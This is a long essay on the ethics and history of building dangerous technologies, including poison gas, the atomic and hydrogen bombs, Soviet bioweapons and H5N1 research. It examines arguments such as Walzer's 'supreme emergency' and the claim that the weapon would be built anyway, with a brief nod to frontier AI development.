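# How scientists justify building dangerous technologies, and how those justifications are judged

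## The cases and the terms used to judge them

Since the First World War, scientists have several times built things that they themselves thought could cause a catastrophe: poison gas, then nuclear weapons, then biological weapons. Some of the people who now develop artificial intelligence (AI) describe their own product as a possible danger to human survival. Historians, philosophers and the scientists themselves have argued for a century about why people build such things and how to judge their reasons, most of all in the case of the atomic bomb. The builders have usually had reasons, and those given for one technology tend to be given again for the next.

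### The cases

The chemist Fritz Haber led the first German gas attack, at Ypres in Belgium, in April 1915, as Mary Crowley (2004) recounts in *Scientists and War*, her report of a talk by the historian Daniel Kevles. The Allies soon had gas too. Crowley gives an estimate of 560,000 gas casualties by the end of the war, but other estimates exceed a million.

The United States ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1945 to have an atomic bomb before Germany did. Germany surrendered before the first bomb was ready, and in August 1945 the United States dropped one each on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and within months President Truman announced that American work on a hydrogen bomb would go ahead. This weapon gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful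 as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States exploded its first in 1952, the Soviet Union followed within a few years, and nobody has used one in war.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which outlaws germ weapons, and then expanded a secret programme to make them. Anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people. The Russian government admitted to the programme in 1992. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The experiments had no military purpose. Journals published both papers in 2012 after a long dispute over whether to print the methods. No known outbreak has come from the work.

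The last case is ongoing, so its outcome is unknown. A handful of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable systems of their time), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build ever more powerful AI. Some aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Yet in 2023 the heads of these three companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

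### Motive and intention

Real cases involve disputed facts, so it is easier to define the terms with an invented one. Suppose a defence ministry offers a chemist a well-paid post in a laboratory developing a new nerve agent. She has debts, finds the chemistry interesting, and believes that a hostile neighbouring country is working on the same agent. She accepts, and tells her friends that she did it to protect her country.

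Steven Sverdlik's *Motive and Rightness* (2011) defines a motive as a person's ultimate desire that explains why an action occurred or why it had some feature. Garrett Pendergraft's review of the book illustrates "ultimate" with a cup of coffee. He drinks it because he wants to be more alert that afternoon, so his motive is the desire to be alert, and he wants the coffee only as a means to that. The chemist wants the synthesis to work. Asked why, she may answer that she wants the ministry to have the agent and, asked again, that she wants her country to be safe. If the answers stop there, safety is her motive. If she would honestly answer that she wants to keep her salary and pay off the bank, her motive is to be out of debt.

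John Stuart Mill, in a footnote to *Utilitarianism* (1863), described intention as what the agent wills to do and motive as the feeling that makes the agent will it. On this account, the chemist intends to make a nerve agent whether she does it for money or for her country. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), thought that ordinary speech distinguishes the two words less sharply and that "motive" has the broader meaning.

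Anscombe also pointed out that one act can be described in several ways, and that a person may do it intentionally under one description but not under another. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention*, Jeff Speaks (2004) imagines himself typing, preparing a handout for his class and, without knowing it, making his computer crash. If asked why he is crashing it, he can only reply that he did not know he was. Similarly, the chemist is distilling a liquid, producing a nerve agent and arming a government all at once, and she knows she is doing all three. If waste from the laboratory is also poisoning a river and she has no idea, she is not poisoning it intentionally, though people may still blame her for failing to find out.

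The agent's use in a war is harder to judge. She may hope that the ministry never fires a shell of it, but the shells deter nobody unless the ministry could fire them, and her job is to make them fit to fire. Defenders and critics of weapons work disagree about whether she intends the deaths or only the threat of deaths, and they can do so while agreeing on every fact about what she did in the laboratory.

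### Stated and operative motives

The reason the chemist gave her friends is her stated motive, the reason a person gives, then or later, for doing the work. Her operative motive is the reason without which she would not have done it. The two can differ even when nobody is lying. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone who vacuums the house early in the morning. There will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may recognise both reasons but act on only one.

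In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson based an influential argument on cases like this. If a person has two reasons to do something and acts on only one, something must make it true that they acted on that one. Davidson's answer was that this reason caused the action. Anscombe had denied that motives are causes, and held that to name a motive is to interpret what somebody did. The notion of an operative motive is closer to Davidson's view, since it depends on what would have happened if the reason had been absent.

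Applying that to the chemist means asking whether she would have taken the post if the salary had been poor, and whether she would have taken it if the neighbouring country had been friendly. If she would have refused without the money but accepted without the threat, then the money was operative, and the defence of her country was a reason she sincerely believed in but did not act on. If she would have refused in either case, both reasons were operative. The definition works less well when either reason alone would have been enough, because then neither counts as operative, and there is no clear answer to what moved her.

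A scientist can also state her motives honestly and still be wrong about them. Anscombe thought that people who act intentionally know why they are acting without having to observe themselves, but Speaks objects that people can deceive themselves about their own reasons. Other people have to rely on documents and conduct, and conduct is most informative when the stated reason disappears, as it did for the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project after he concluded that Germany was not going to build a bomb.

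### Justification and excuse

Suppose the ministry has now used the agent against a town, and a reporter asks the chemist to answer for her part in it. J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) distinguishes two kinds of reply. A justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances. The chemist would say that the danger was real and that nothing else could have held the neighbour off. An excuse admits that the act was wrong or regrettable but denies that the person is fully to blame, or to blame at all. The chemist would say that the ministry had told her the compound was a pesticide. Austin's own example was the word "murdered". Someone who objects to it because the killing took place in battle is offering a justification, and someone who objects because the killing was accidental, though reckless, is offering an excuse. Austin added that few excuses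 clear a person completely. Even if the chemist believed the compound was a pesticide, she may still look careless for never having asked why soldiers were guarding it.

Evidence that defeats a justification may leave an excuse intact, and the reverse is also true. If historians later show that the neighbouring country had no nerve agent and no plans for one, the chemist's claim that she was right becomes hard to defend, but she can still say she was deceived. If they find toxicity reports she signed, her pesticide excuse fails, but her claim that the country needed the weapon is unaffected.

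Austin was sure that the two kinds of defence are distinct in principle, but he admitted that people confuse them. A man who pleads provocation may mean that rage left him less than fully responsible, or that the injury entitled him to hit back. "I had no choice" is similarly ambiguous. The chemist might say it because the police had threatened her children and fear overcame her, or because she thinks that saving her children justified what she did. Marcia Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that justifications and excuses both exculpate, and that it has proved hard to agree on how they differ in doing so. *Excuse, justification and collapse*, an article on morality and criminal law, considers whether every excuse might actually be a justification, which would make the conduct permissible. It finds the prospects for ruling this out within morality bleak, at least without relying on a particular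 moral theory.

### Why the motive does not settle whether the act was right

Even if the chemist acted out of love for her country, that would not by itself make her action right. Mill argued that motive has much to do with the worth of the agent but nothing to do with the morality of the action. In his examples, someone who betrays a trusting friend commits a crime even if he does it to serve another friend to whom he owes more, and someone who saves a person from drowning does right even if he hopes for a reward.

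The reasons that favour an act can differ from the reasons that move a person to do it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may still reduce child obesity, which is a reason for it whatever her motive. Likewise, if the nerve agent prevents an invasion, that counts in favour of the chemist's work even if she cared only about her debts. If there was no threat, her fear of invasion explains why she took the post but does not count in favour of taking it. In the same way, Othello's false belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he killed her but gives no support to the killing.

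The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected to Mill's view with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and who saves the man from drowning in order to torture him. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. He held that the morality of an act depends on what the agent wills to do, and that the tyrant's rescue is a different act because it is the first step of something far more atrocious than letting the man drown. Motive makes no difference to the morality, he said, when it makes no difference in the act. This condition matters for weapons work because a scientist's motive can affect what she does later. A chemist who works because she fears a neighbouring country has a reason to stop when that country disarms, while one who works for the salary does not. They may do the same things for two years and very different things in the third.

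Some philosophers think that Mill conceded too little. According to a review of Sverdlik's book in *Ethics* (2012), Mill, H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross are among those who held that motive never affects whether an act is right. Sverdlik argues that it sometimes does. For example, refusing to shake somebody's hand may be harmless in itself but wrong when the motive is racism. He explains this by consequences, since a motive can alter how a person performs an act and how others respond to it. He accepts, as a drawback of this explanation, that a racist motive nobody could ever detect would not make the refusal wrong. Liezl van Zyl examines cases of this kind in *Motive and right action* (2010) and argues that each has some other explanation. The dispute matters less for the chemist than one might expect, because both sides can agree that greed might lead her to hide a failed safety test and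 that hiding it would be wrong.

Mill wrote that motives make a great difference to what we think of the agent, especially when they reveal a settled disposition that is likely to lead to useful or harmful actions. A government choosing someone to run its next weapons laboratory has good reason to ask why the chemist took her last job, even if it has already decided that the work was right.

### Four defences and a refusal

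Builders have mostly offered justifications, with an excuse mixed in here and there. The chemist could try any of four.

- An enemy may build the weapon first, and a country without it would then be helpless; in the extreme case this is an appeal to what the political philosopher Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, a danger so grave and so near that it may permit acts otherwise forbidden.
- Somebody else would have taken the post if she had refused it, so that her refusal would have changed nothing (the replaceability argument), or would have handed the work to a less careful person (the careful-builder argument).
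- Scientists only make the weapon, and the governments and generals who decide on its use must answer for it.
- Nobody can prepare for a danger without studying it, and the protection or knowledge that comes from the work outweighs the risk.

The position opposed to all four is that designing such weapons is wrong whatever the motive, and that scientists should refuse to do it. Rotblat (2000) recalls in *Bomb parents wonder what they did wrong* that the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the atomic bomb, opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds but later agreed to work on it because the Russians were going to have it. In 1995 Bethe called on scientists to stop all work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

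The defences and the refusal differ partly over facts. They differ on how near the danger was, whether someone else would have done the work, what the builders could foresee, and whether they acted for the reasons they gave. Evidence cannot settle the moral part of the disagreement, which is about whether responsibility passes to the person who gives the order and whether there are things that no emergency permits anyone to make. AI raises a further difficulty because the refusal is aimed at weapons. Haber meant his gas to kill, but the flu researchers made a dangerous virus in the hope of learning how to stop one, and the AI companies sell a general-purpose product from which they expect great benefits. An argument against designing weapons may apply to these researchers and companies only in part, or may not apply at all without another premise.

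## The enemy may build it first

The chemist told her friends that a hostile neighbour was working on the same nerve agent. Several physicists reasoned the same way about Germany in 1939 and 1940. Theirs is probably the strongest version of this defence on record, because the enemy was Hitler and some of them hated the thought of making weapons at all.

### The memorandum of March 1940

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote for the British authorities in March 1940. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the light isotope U-235. Frisch and Peierls thought that if a factory could separate enough of it, any piece above a "critical size" of roughly a pound would explode, while smaller pieces would be harmless. A bomb could therefore carry the uranium in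 two parts a few inches apart, with a mechanism to bring them together. They estimated that it would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city, and expected the radiation to kill people several miles downwind.

Frisch and Peierls said they were not competent to discuss the strategic value of such a bomb, but, as the American Nuclear Society notes in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, they went on to discuss it. They wrote that no material or structure could resist the bomb and that radiation would keep both attackers and defenders out of the area for several days. Because the wind would spread the radioactive material, they thought Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, and this, they wrote, "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country." They also considered exploding it under water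 near a naval base, but concluded that flooding and radiation would kill many civilians there too.

They turned only then to Germany, about which they had no information. Because all the theoretical data were in print, they found it "quite conceivable" that Germans were developing the weapon. A separation plant might be too small to attract attention, so they suggested looking for indirect signs, such as what Germany was doing with the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separation. They also admitted that perhaps nobody in Germany had thought of the weapon, so they wanted the paper kept secret in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea.

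They explicitly assumed that Germany had the bomb or was going to have it. In that case, no shelters would protect people on a large scale, and the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb. They therefore recommended that Britain start production as soon as possible, even if it did not intend to attack anyone with the bomb. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so it would be too late to begin once Germany was known to have the weapon.

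On this argument, even a modest chance of a German bomb is a reason for Britain to start building its own. The reasoning depends on comparing two mistakes, though Frisch and Peierls did not set it out that way. Building a bomb when Germany did not would waste money and labour in the middle of a war, but failing to build one when Germany did would be far worse, because Britain would have no answer. The comparison leaves out that a country that builds a bomb needlessly still has it afterwards and may find another use for it.

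The urgency also came partly from an error. Frisch and Peierls said that the critical size was their only real uncertainty, and their estimate of a pound was far too low. The Hiroshima bomb, dropped more than five years after the memorandum, contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. If a pound had been enough, Germany could have been much closer to a bomb than it was.

### Einstein's letter and Rotblat's rationale

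Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt in a letter dated 2 August 1939, a month before the war began. He had worked on it with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might soon be possible and that bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He said a single bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port and some of the land around it.

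Einstein's evidence about Germany was thin. At the end of the letter, Einstein (1939) reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He connected this with the attachment of a senior German official's son, von Weizsäcker, to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work on uranium. He asked for support for research but made no moral argument, leaving Roosevelt to see why the German activity mattered. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said that he would never have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail. By his own account, then, fear of a German bomb was decisive.

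Joseph Rotblat worked out the moral argument more fully, and he did so before he began work on the bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says the idea of the bomb came to him in February 1939 in Poland, after his experiments had shown that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. He calculated that a chain reaction could release a great deal of energy in less than a microsecond. He tried to put this out of his mind, since he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German physicists might have fewer scruples. He also came to think that the ideals of science, which forbade him to work on a bomb, would not survive a Nazi victory. He moved to England and argued with himself through the summer. Germany overran Poland in September, and towards the end of the year he began experiments in Liverpool.

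Rotblat was able to begin work on the bomb because he distinguished between having it and using it. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), his account of those years, he explains that he wanted the Allies to have the bomb only so that they could threaten to retaliate. He never envisaged its use, even against Germany. Frisch and Peierls had only doubted whether Britain could use the weapon, but Rotblat excluded use altogether and saw the bomb as a way to make sure that nobody else exploded one. He admitted that the argument had served to quiet his conscience. It may still be a good argument, but because it had that effect, it deserves a harder look than he had reason to give it in 1939.

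### The argument in premises

Put together, the memorandum and Rotblat's rationale give an argument of this kind:

1. Scientists can probably make a weapon of enormous power.
2. A hostile state may make it before we do.
3. If that state alone had the weapon, the result would be a catastrophe.
4. Only the threat of a reply in kind could hold it back.
5. If we wait for proof that the enemy has the weapon, we shall start too late.
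6. Our own government will keep the weapon as a threat and will not put it to other uses.
7. It is permissible to make a weapon for the sake of such a threat, even if it would be wrong to use it.

Therefore our scientists may make it, and perhaps they ought to.

The last premise is moral. The claim about catastrophe is partly moral, since it depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and partly a forecast of what the enemy would do. The other premises are factual, although in 1940 many were predictions that nobody could check. An opponent may therefore accept the moral premise and still reject the conclusion.

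German scientists worked on uranium but came nowhere near a bomb. The belief that they might build one first was mistaken, but not necessarily unreasonable. The mathematician John Lamperti thinks the Allies would have done better not to build the bomb, but he says in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012) that a strong case for this exists only with hindsight. He does not see how anyone could have justified a refusal in 1940 or 1941, when a German programme seemed likely to be well under way. He finds dissenters on every later question, including the bombing of Japanese cities and the hydrogen bomb, but knows of no well-informed Western physicist who rejected the first step.

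Rotblat later rejected the claim that a threat would hold the enemy back. In a paper on the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's site, he argues that deterrence might work on a rational leader, but that Hitler was not one. He was convinced, though he could not prove it, that Hitler's last order from the Berlin bunker would have been to drop the bomb on London, whatever the retribution for Germany. If he was right, an Allied bomb would have been useless as a deterrent, the only purpose he had accepted for it. It might still have deterred Hitler earlier in the war, when he had more to lose, and Rotblat's objection does not cover that case.

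Frisch and Peierls passed over the premise about the builders' own government, and that premise was the first to fail. Some of the people who made the bomb meant it as a threat against Hitler, but the government owned it. In March 1944, by Rotblat's account, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner at Los Alamos that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Few of the scientists left when the German danger passed.

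Building the bomb also took people away from other work. When J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the laboratory at Los Alamos, offered the physicist Isidor Rabi the post of associate director, Rabi turned it down and stayed with radar, saying the Allies could lose the war without it. Lamperti argues that by drawing physicists away from radar, the bomb project must have lengthened the war with Germany to some extent. Rabi also disliked bombing, and his family did not want to move, so strategy was not his only reason. Still, he feared a Nazi victory as much as anyone at Los Alamos. That fear was a reason to help beat Germany, but choosing the bomb over other war work also depended on a belief about how soon a bomb could matter.

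### Supreme emergency

The physicists' argument resembles one that Michael Walzer made about soldiers and statesmen. In 1939, when Winston Churchill wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway, he called Britain's position a "supreme emergency". Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, calls this rhetorical heightening but thinks the phrase contains a real idea. He argues that such an emergency can justify acts that are normally forbidden in war, above all attacks on people who are not fighting.

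Walzer argues that a danger can permit a country to kill civilians only if it is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Most defeats are not serious enough, even if a country loses territory or pays an indemnity and its leaders say that their backs are to the wall. He considers Nazism different because its victory would have threatened everything decent in human life.

Walzer's test case is the British bombing of German cities. The bombers could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that reached their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Britain could realistically either bomb whole cities or give up its strategic bombing offensive. Walzer imagines having to decide whether to "wager" a crime that is certain, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi triumph. He thinks he must, provided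 he has studied the case, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives. He limits this to the period from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. The raids killed some 300,000 Germans, the great majority of them after the emergency had passed. Walzer insists that even in an emergency the victims keep their rights and killing them remains a crime.

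The physicists have a harder time meeting the condition that the danger be near. Frisch and Peierls wrote in March 1940, before the fall of France, during the months of little fighting in the west that Walzer says were not yet a supreme emergency. Einstein wrote before the war began. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, three years after the period in which Walzer would have allowed the bombing of cities. A defender might reply that a German bomb was a separate danger from the German army and could have reversed the war even in 1944. Walzer seems to agree. He says that the atomic scientists had a supreme emergency of their own, which ended in November 1944 with the discovery that the Germans had made little progress. But as the political scientist Alex Bellamy reads Walzer's test in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), a feared future danger, such as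 a bomb that Germany might have some day, is not enough.

Bellamy rejects the exception altogether. Walzer bases civilian immunity on human rights but lets a political community set those rights aside to save itself, and Bellamy finds this hard to distinguish from the utilitarianism Walzer condemns. Bellamy also argues that every exception weakens the most important restraint on modern war. He disputes the history, because Britain in 1940 had help from Australia, Canada, India and resistance fighters in Europe. Finally, he objects on strategic grounds that there are always better means of winning than attacking the innocent, and Walzer himself allows such attacks only when no other means remain.

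Bellamy's strategic point is partly right about the bomb. Other means did defeat Germany, and Rabi backed them at the time. But a government choosing how to fight an army knows roughly what that army can do, while the physicists were trying to guard against a weapon no one had seen and could not be sure that tanks and radar would be enough.

### Whether building needs the same licence as using

If building a weapon were justified only in a supreme emergency in Walzer's full sense, which requires the danger to be near, the defence would fail in almost every case. As Frisch and Peierls themselves argued, by then it is too late to start. Their defence works only if building a weapon requires less justification than using one.

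There is a good case for distinguishing building a bomb from using it, since a stored bomb kills nobody and a government can dismantle it. Walzer's discussion of nuclear deterrence after 1945 starts from the same distinction. The theologian Paul Ramsey had compared deterrence to making motorists drive carefully by tying babies to their bumpers. Walzer answers that the babies would suffer, whereas the civilians whom a nuclear power threatens lead normal lives, because the threat does not injure or confine them.

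But Walzer does not excuse the threat. He accepts Ramsey's principle that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to threaten it and mean it. Governments do mean it, at least conditionally, since they train thousands of people to carry out the killing on command. He compares them with a police force that deterred murder by threatening to kill murderers' families and friends, which would be repugnant even if the police never had to do it. In a footnote he imagines a computer that fires the missiles automatically after an enemy attack, so that nobody has to decide on the reply. He says the people who designed the program and the leaders who ordered it would still be responsible for the second slaughter, because they had planned for it to happen under certain conditions. He is talking about programmers, but the same reasoning applies to a physicist who designs the warhead.

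Rotblat's position was that a scientist could justify building the bomb if he never meant anyone to use it. This is weaker than it looks because, like the chemist's shells, the bomb deters nobody unless somebody is ready to use it, or seems to be. Ramsey suggested that possessing nuclear weapons is enough of a threat without anyone having to state one. Walzer rejects this. He accepts that owning a rifle doesn't show whether it is for hunting or murder, but argues that a country that holds nuclear weapons to deter others is responsible for the threat it relies on, even if it never states it. A scientist who personally rules out use is in a similar position, because he is supplying people who may be willing to use the weapon.

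Walzer concludes that deterrence is immoral but defends it anyway. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition," he writes of the years after 1945, and there may be no other practical way for suspicious states to cope with it. This stretches his own terms. He required the danger to be close so that leaders could not invoke emergency whenever they were frightened, and a permanent emergency is hard to distinguish from permission to invoke it at any time.

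It seems more accurate to say that the danger must be as grave to justify building a weapon as to justify using it, but need not be as near. A government can often put off killing civilians, and it may find another way out in the meantime. A weapon that takes years to make has to be started early, so requiring an immediate danger would forbid the only timely response. The danger must still be grave because the weapon, once built, will also be available for lesser quarrels. This is why the philosopher John Forge objects that a design outlasts the emergency that called for it. Anyone who builds a weapon against a distant danger therefore has a greater duty than the bomber pilot of 1940 to keep checking whether the danger is still there, and to be willing to stop when it has gone.

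Even after he turned against deterrence, Rotblat did not rule out accepting the argument again. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### The same reasoning on other sides

Walzer's argument is easy to accept when the enemy is Nazi Germany. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron considers, among other questions, whether our enemies could also claim the supreme emergency exemption. *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, an essay on Walzer's argument, gives a reading that would exclude some of them, because a state could claim the exemption only if it were the victim of aggression and faced catastrophic defeat. The people who made weapons for other governments usually believed that their own country met such conditions.

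Fritz Haber thought Germany was in the right. In October 1914 he signed a manifesto in which ninety-three German scholars and artists denied that their country had caused the war or wronged Belgium. The scientists who worked on gas with him included the physicist James Franck and the chemist Otto Hahn. In his memoirs Hahn recalled objecting that gas would violate the Hague Convention, which restricted poison weapons. Haber answered that the French had already used gas in rifle ammunition, and that gas would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. He regarded the work as service to his country, and people still attribute to him the saying that a scientist belongs to humanity in peacetime and to the fatherland in war. He later told German officers that gas was no crueller than flying metal.

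Haber told Hahn that the French had used gas first. This has the form of the enemy-first argument, but the facts hardly support it. The French had used an irritant with little effect, and Germany began killing with gas on a large scale at Ypres. The argument fits the Allied chemists much better, because after Ypres they knew that Germany had the weapon. The British released their own chlorine at Loos five months later. Haber's other defence was that gas would save lives by ending the war sooner, but the war went on for more than three years after Ypres.

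The claim that gas would save lives by shortening the war is a different argument, because it does not depend on what the enemy is making. Defenders of the Hiroshima bomb used it too. Walzer rejects it in their case because he thinks such calculations can override the rules of war only when a country faces disaster, never when the only issue is how fast or how completely it wins. Germany in 1915 was fighting on foreign soil and faced nothing like massacre if it lost. Haber's argument therefore fails Walzer's test because the danger to Germany was not grave enough, regardless of who was to blame for the war or how sincere Haber's patriotism may have been.

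Ken Alibek was a deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, and he moved to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (1999) he recalls that when he was a young recruit, an officer told him that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited such work, but that the Americans, who had also signed it, were lying. Alibek believed him. In fact President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, three years before the treaty. Alibek writes that he was persuaded of this only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no such programme.

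The suspicion had some basis, since the treaty provided for no inspections. But the argument would have been weak even if the officer had been right. A threat to reply in kind can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet government denied having germ weapons. It also had thousands of nuclear warheads it could use to answer a germ attack. The false report excuses Alibek and his colleagues more than it justifies their work. They were deceived about the Americans but not about the treaty, and those who learned what it prohibited had a reason to ask for better evidence than an officer's word, though asking was dangerous in the Soviet system.

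A false belief about an enemy undermines the conclusion in that case, but it does not show that the reasoning is bad. If it did, the physicists of 1940 would be as much at fault as Alibek, because they were also wrong about how far the enemy had got. But the physicists based their guess on published science and said how uncertain it was, while Alibek relied on what he was told by the people who wanted him to do the work.

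Andrei Sakharov's case is the most troublesome, because his premises were largely true. He joined the Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons and had already used two of them. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he says he understood how terrible and inhuman the weapon was. He had not fought in the Second World War and thought of himself as a soldier in a new scientific war. He and his colleagues believed their work was essential to keep a balance in the world. An opponent might object that he was arming Stalin's Soviet Union, and that a tyranny has no right to this justification. Walzer's account of deterrence gives that objection little support. He holds that any state facing a nuclear adversary will seek safety in a balance of terror, whatever the ideologies involved, because it cannot defend itself without threatening nuclear retaliation.

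In both countries, the weakest point in the case for the hydrogen bomb was the claim that a country needed one to answer an enemy's. In 1949 the American Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it. According to Lamperti, most of them argued that even if the Russians used such a weapon, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Rabi and Enrico Fermi went further. They wanted the President to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it, and pointed out that other countries could detect a test even without inspections. Truman went ahead with the programme. Sakharov's side had only just tested its first atomic bomb and could not yet rely on a large stock.

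Sakharov later doubted that American restraint would have changed anything. He wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, understood what the hydrogen bomb could do, and would have seen an American halt as a trick or as stupidity and exploited it as soon as possible. This supports the American builders' fear that the enemy would build the bomb, but it does not answer the advisers' point that atomic bombs would have been a sufficient reply. It also makes the Soviet bomb look less like a response. If Stalin would have built it anyway, Sakharov's wish for balance explains why he worked on the bomb better than it explains why his government built it.

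Two opposing groups of scientists could thus make the same argument about each other, each with good evidence, and both could be right about the enemy. That does not refute the argument, since neither group could disarm the other by refusing to work. Walzer says that mutual disarmament would clearly be better, but that it requires both countries to act together, and either one alone will probably choose deterrence. The premises do, however, leave out how our own work affects the enemy's. American and Soviet weapons work each gave the other side's scientists a reason to continue. AI developers who argue that China will get there first can likewise be asked whether their own work spurs China's. Frisch and Peierls noticed a small part of this problem in 1940, when they asked for secrecy in case word of a British bomb gave a German the idea.

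## It will be built anyway, and others decide its use

Frisch and Peierls had hoped that secrecy would help. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron and directed the Liverpool laboratory where Rotblat worked, came to think that other people were bound to have the same idea and that sooner or later some country would act on it. In the interview *James Chadwick* (1969), he told Charles Weiner that he realised in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was not only possible but inevitable. He felt he could discuss this with nobody, because Frisch and Rotblat, his leading colleagues, were not British citizens and the others were too young. He slept so badly that he started taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he thought he had taken them every night since.

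If Chadwick was right that the bomb was inevitable, refusing to work on it could only have changed who had it first, and when.

### How far the bomb was inevitable

J. Robert Oppenheimer had a more general reason for thinking that such things are bound to come. He said that scientists find the deep things because it is possible to find them, not because they are useful, a remark the historian Richard Rhodes quotes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes’ Interview* (2013), Rhodes similarly calls the atomic bomb's creation inevitable, given how scientific research works.

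Chadwick's recollections support this in the case of fission. In the 1930s he and Maurice Goldhaber bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting it to break up, but they missed the fission because they had covered the uranium with foil to stop its natural alpha radiation. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome and the Joliot-Curies in Paris got odd results but didn't see what they meant. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin identified one of the products as barium at the end of 1938. With so many laboratories close to the discovery, somebody was going to find fission within a few years.

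The bomb was a different kind of achievement, as Oppenheimer told the scientists of Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director. He said that atomic weapons had involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he did not feel he and his colleagues had learned very much, in a deep sense, from making them (*Farewell, Los Alamos*, reprinted by the laboratory in 2023). Making them took about two billion dollars, more than a hundred thousand workers and a president willing to provide both. Curiosity may be enough to explain the discovery of a natural process, but it does not explain an industrial programme on that scale.

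Chadwick nearly dropped the idea. In the autumn of 1939 Edward Appleton, the secretary of the government's research department, asked him whether uranium had any military use. Chadwick and the theorist Maurice Pryce worked out the critical size, using a measurement by Merle Tuve's American group of how readily fast neutrons split uranium. They got nearly a ton of U-235, far more than anyone could hope to separate, and Chadwick told Appleton that the idea did not seem promising. Over Christmas he began to suspect that Tuve's figure was too low, and on 26 December he wrote to Appleton to say he would measure it himself. He eventually got a figure three or four times as high. Chadwick was busy, with half his staff away on radar, and might well have trusted the published figure. If he had, he would have gone on believing that the bomb was impractical.

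So Chadwick's claim is plausible in a modest form. Once physicists knew about fission, several countries could have built a bomb within a decade or two, and it would have been surprising if none had. It is much less plausible that, whatever the Manhattan Project's scientists did, some country would have had one by August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

A defender can reply that a later bomb might have been worse, since two hostile countries might have built up stocks in secret and used them in a larger war. Oppenheimer reported that some of his colleagues had reasoned this way. They thought it wrong to leave the world under threat from a weapon not yet built, and they expected people who had just lived through a terrible war to be unusually ready to deal with it. But a defender who argues this is claiming that building the bomb early was the better choice, and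 is no longer appealing to inevitability.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard tried to hold back the bomb before anyone had started work on it. In early 1939 the crucial question was whether uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was also looking for neutrons, and suggested that they not publish any positive result. In March Szilard and Fermi, working in New York, both found neutrons. Fermi thought a bomb unlikely and disliked secrecy, but he agreed to hold back his paper.

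The French did not agree. They published their discovery of the neutrons in *Nature* in March and turned down a further appeal in early April, partly because they thought the news was already out. They then published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Within days physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about uranium, and before the end of April officials in Berlin had met to discuss it. Szilard and Fermi gave up and published too.

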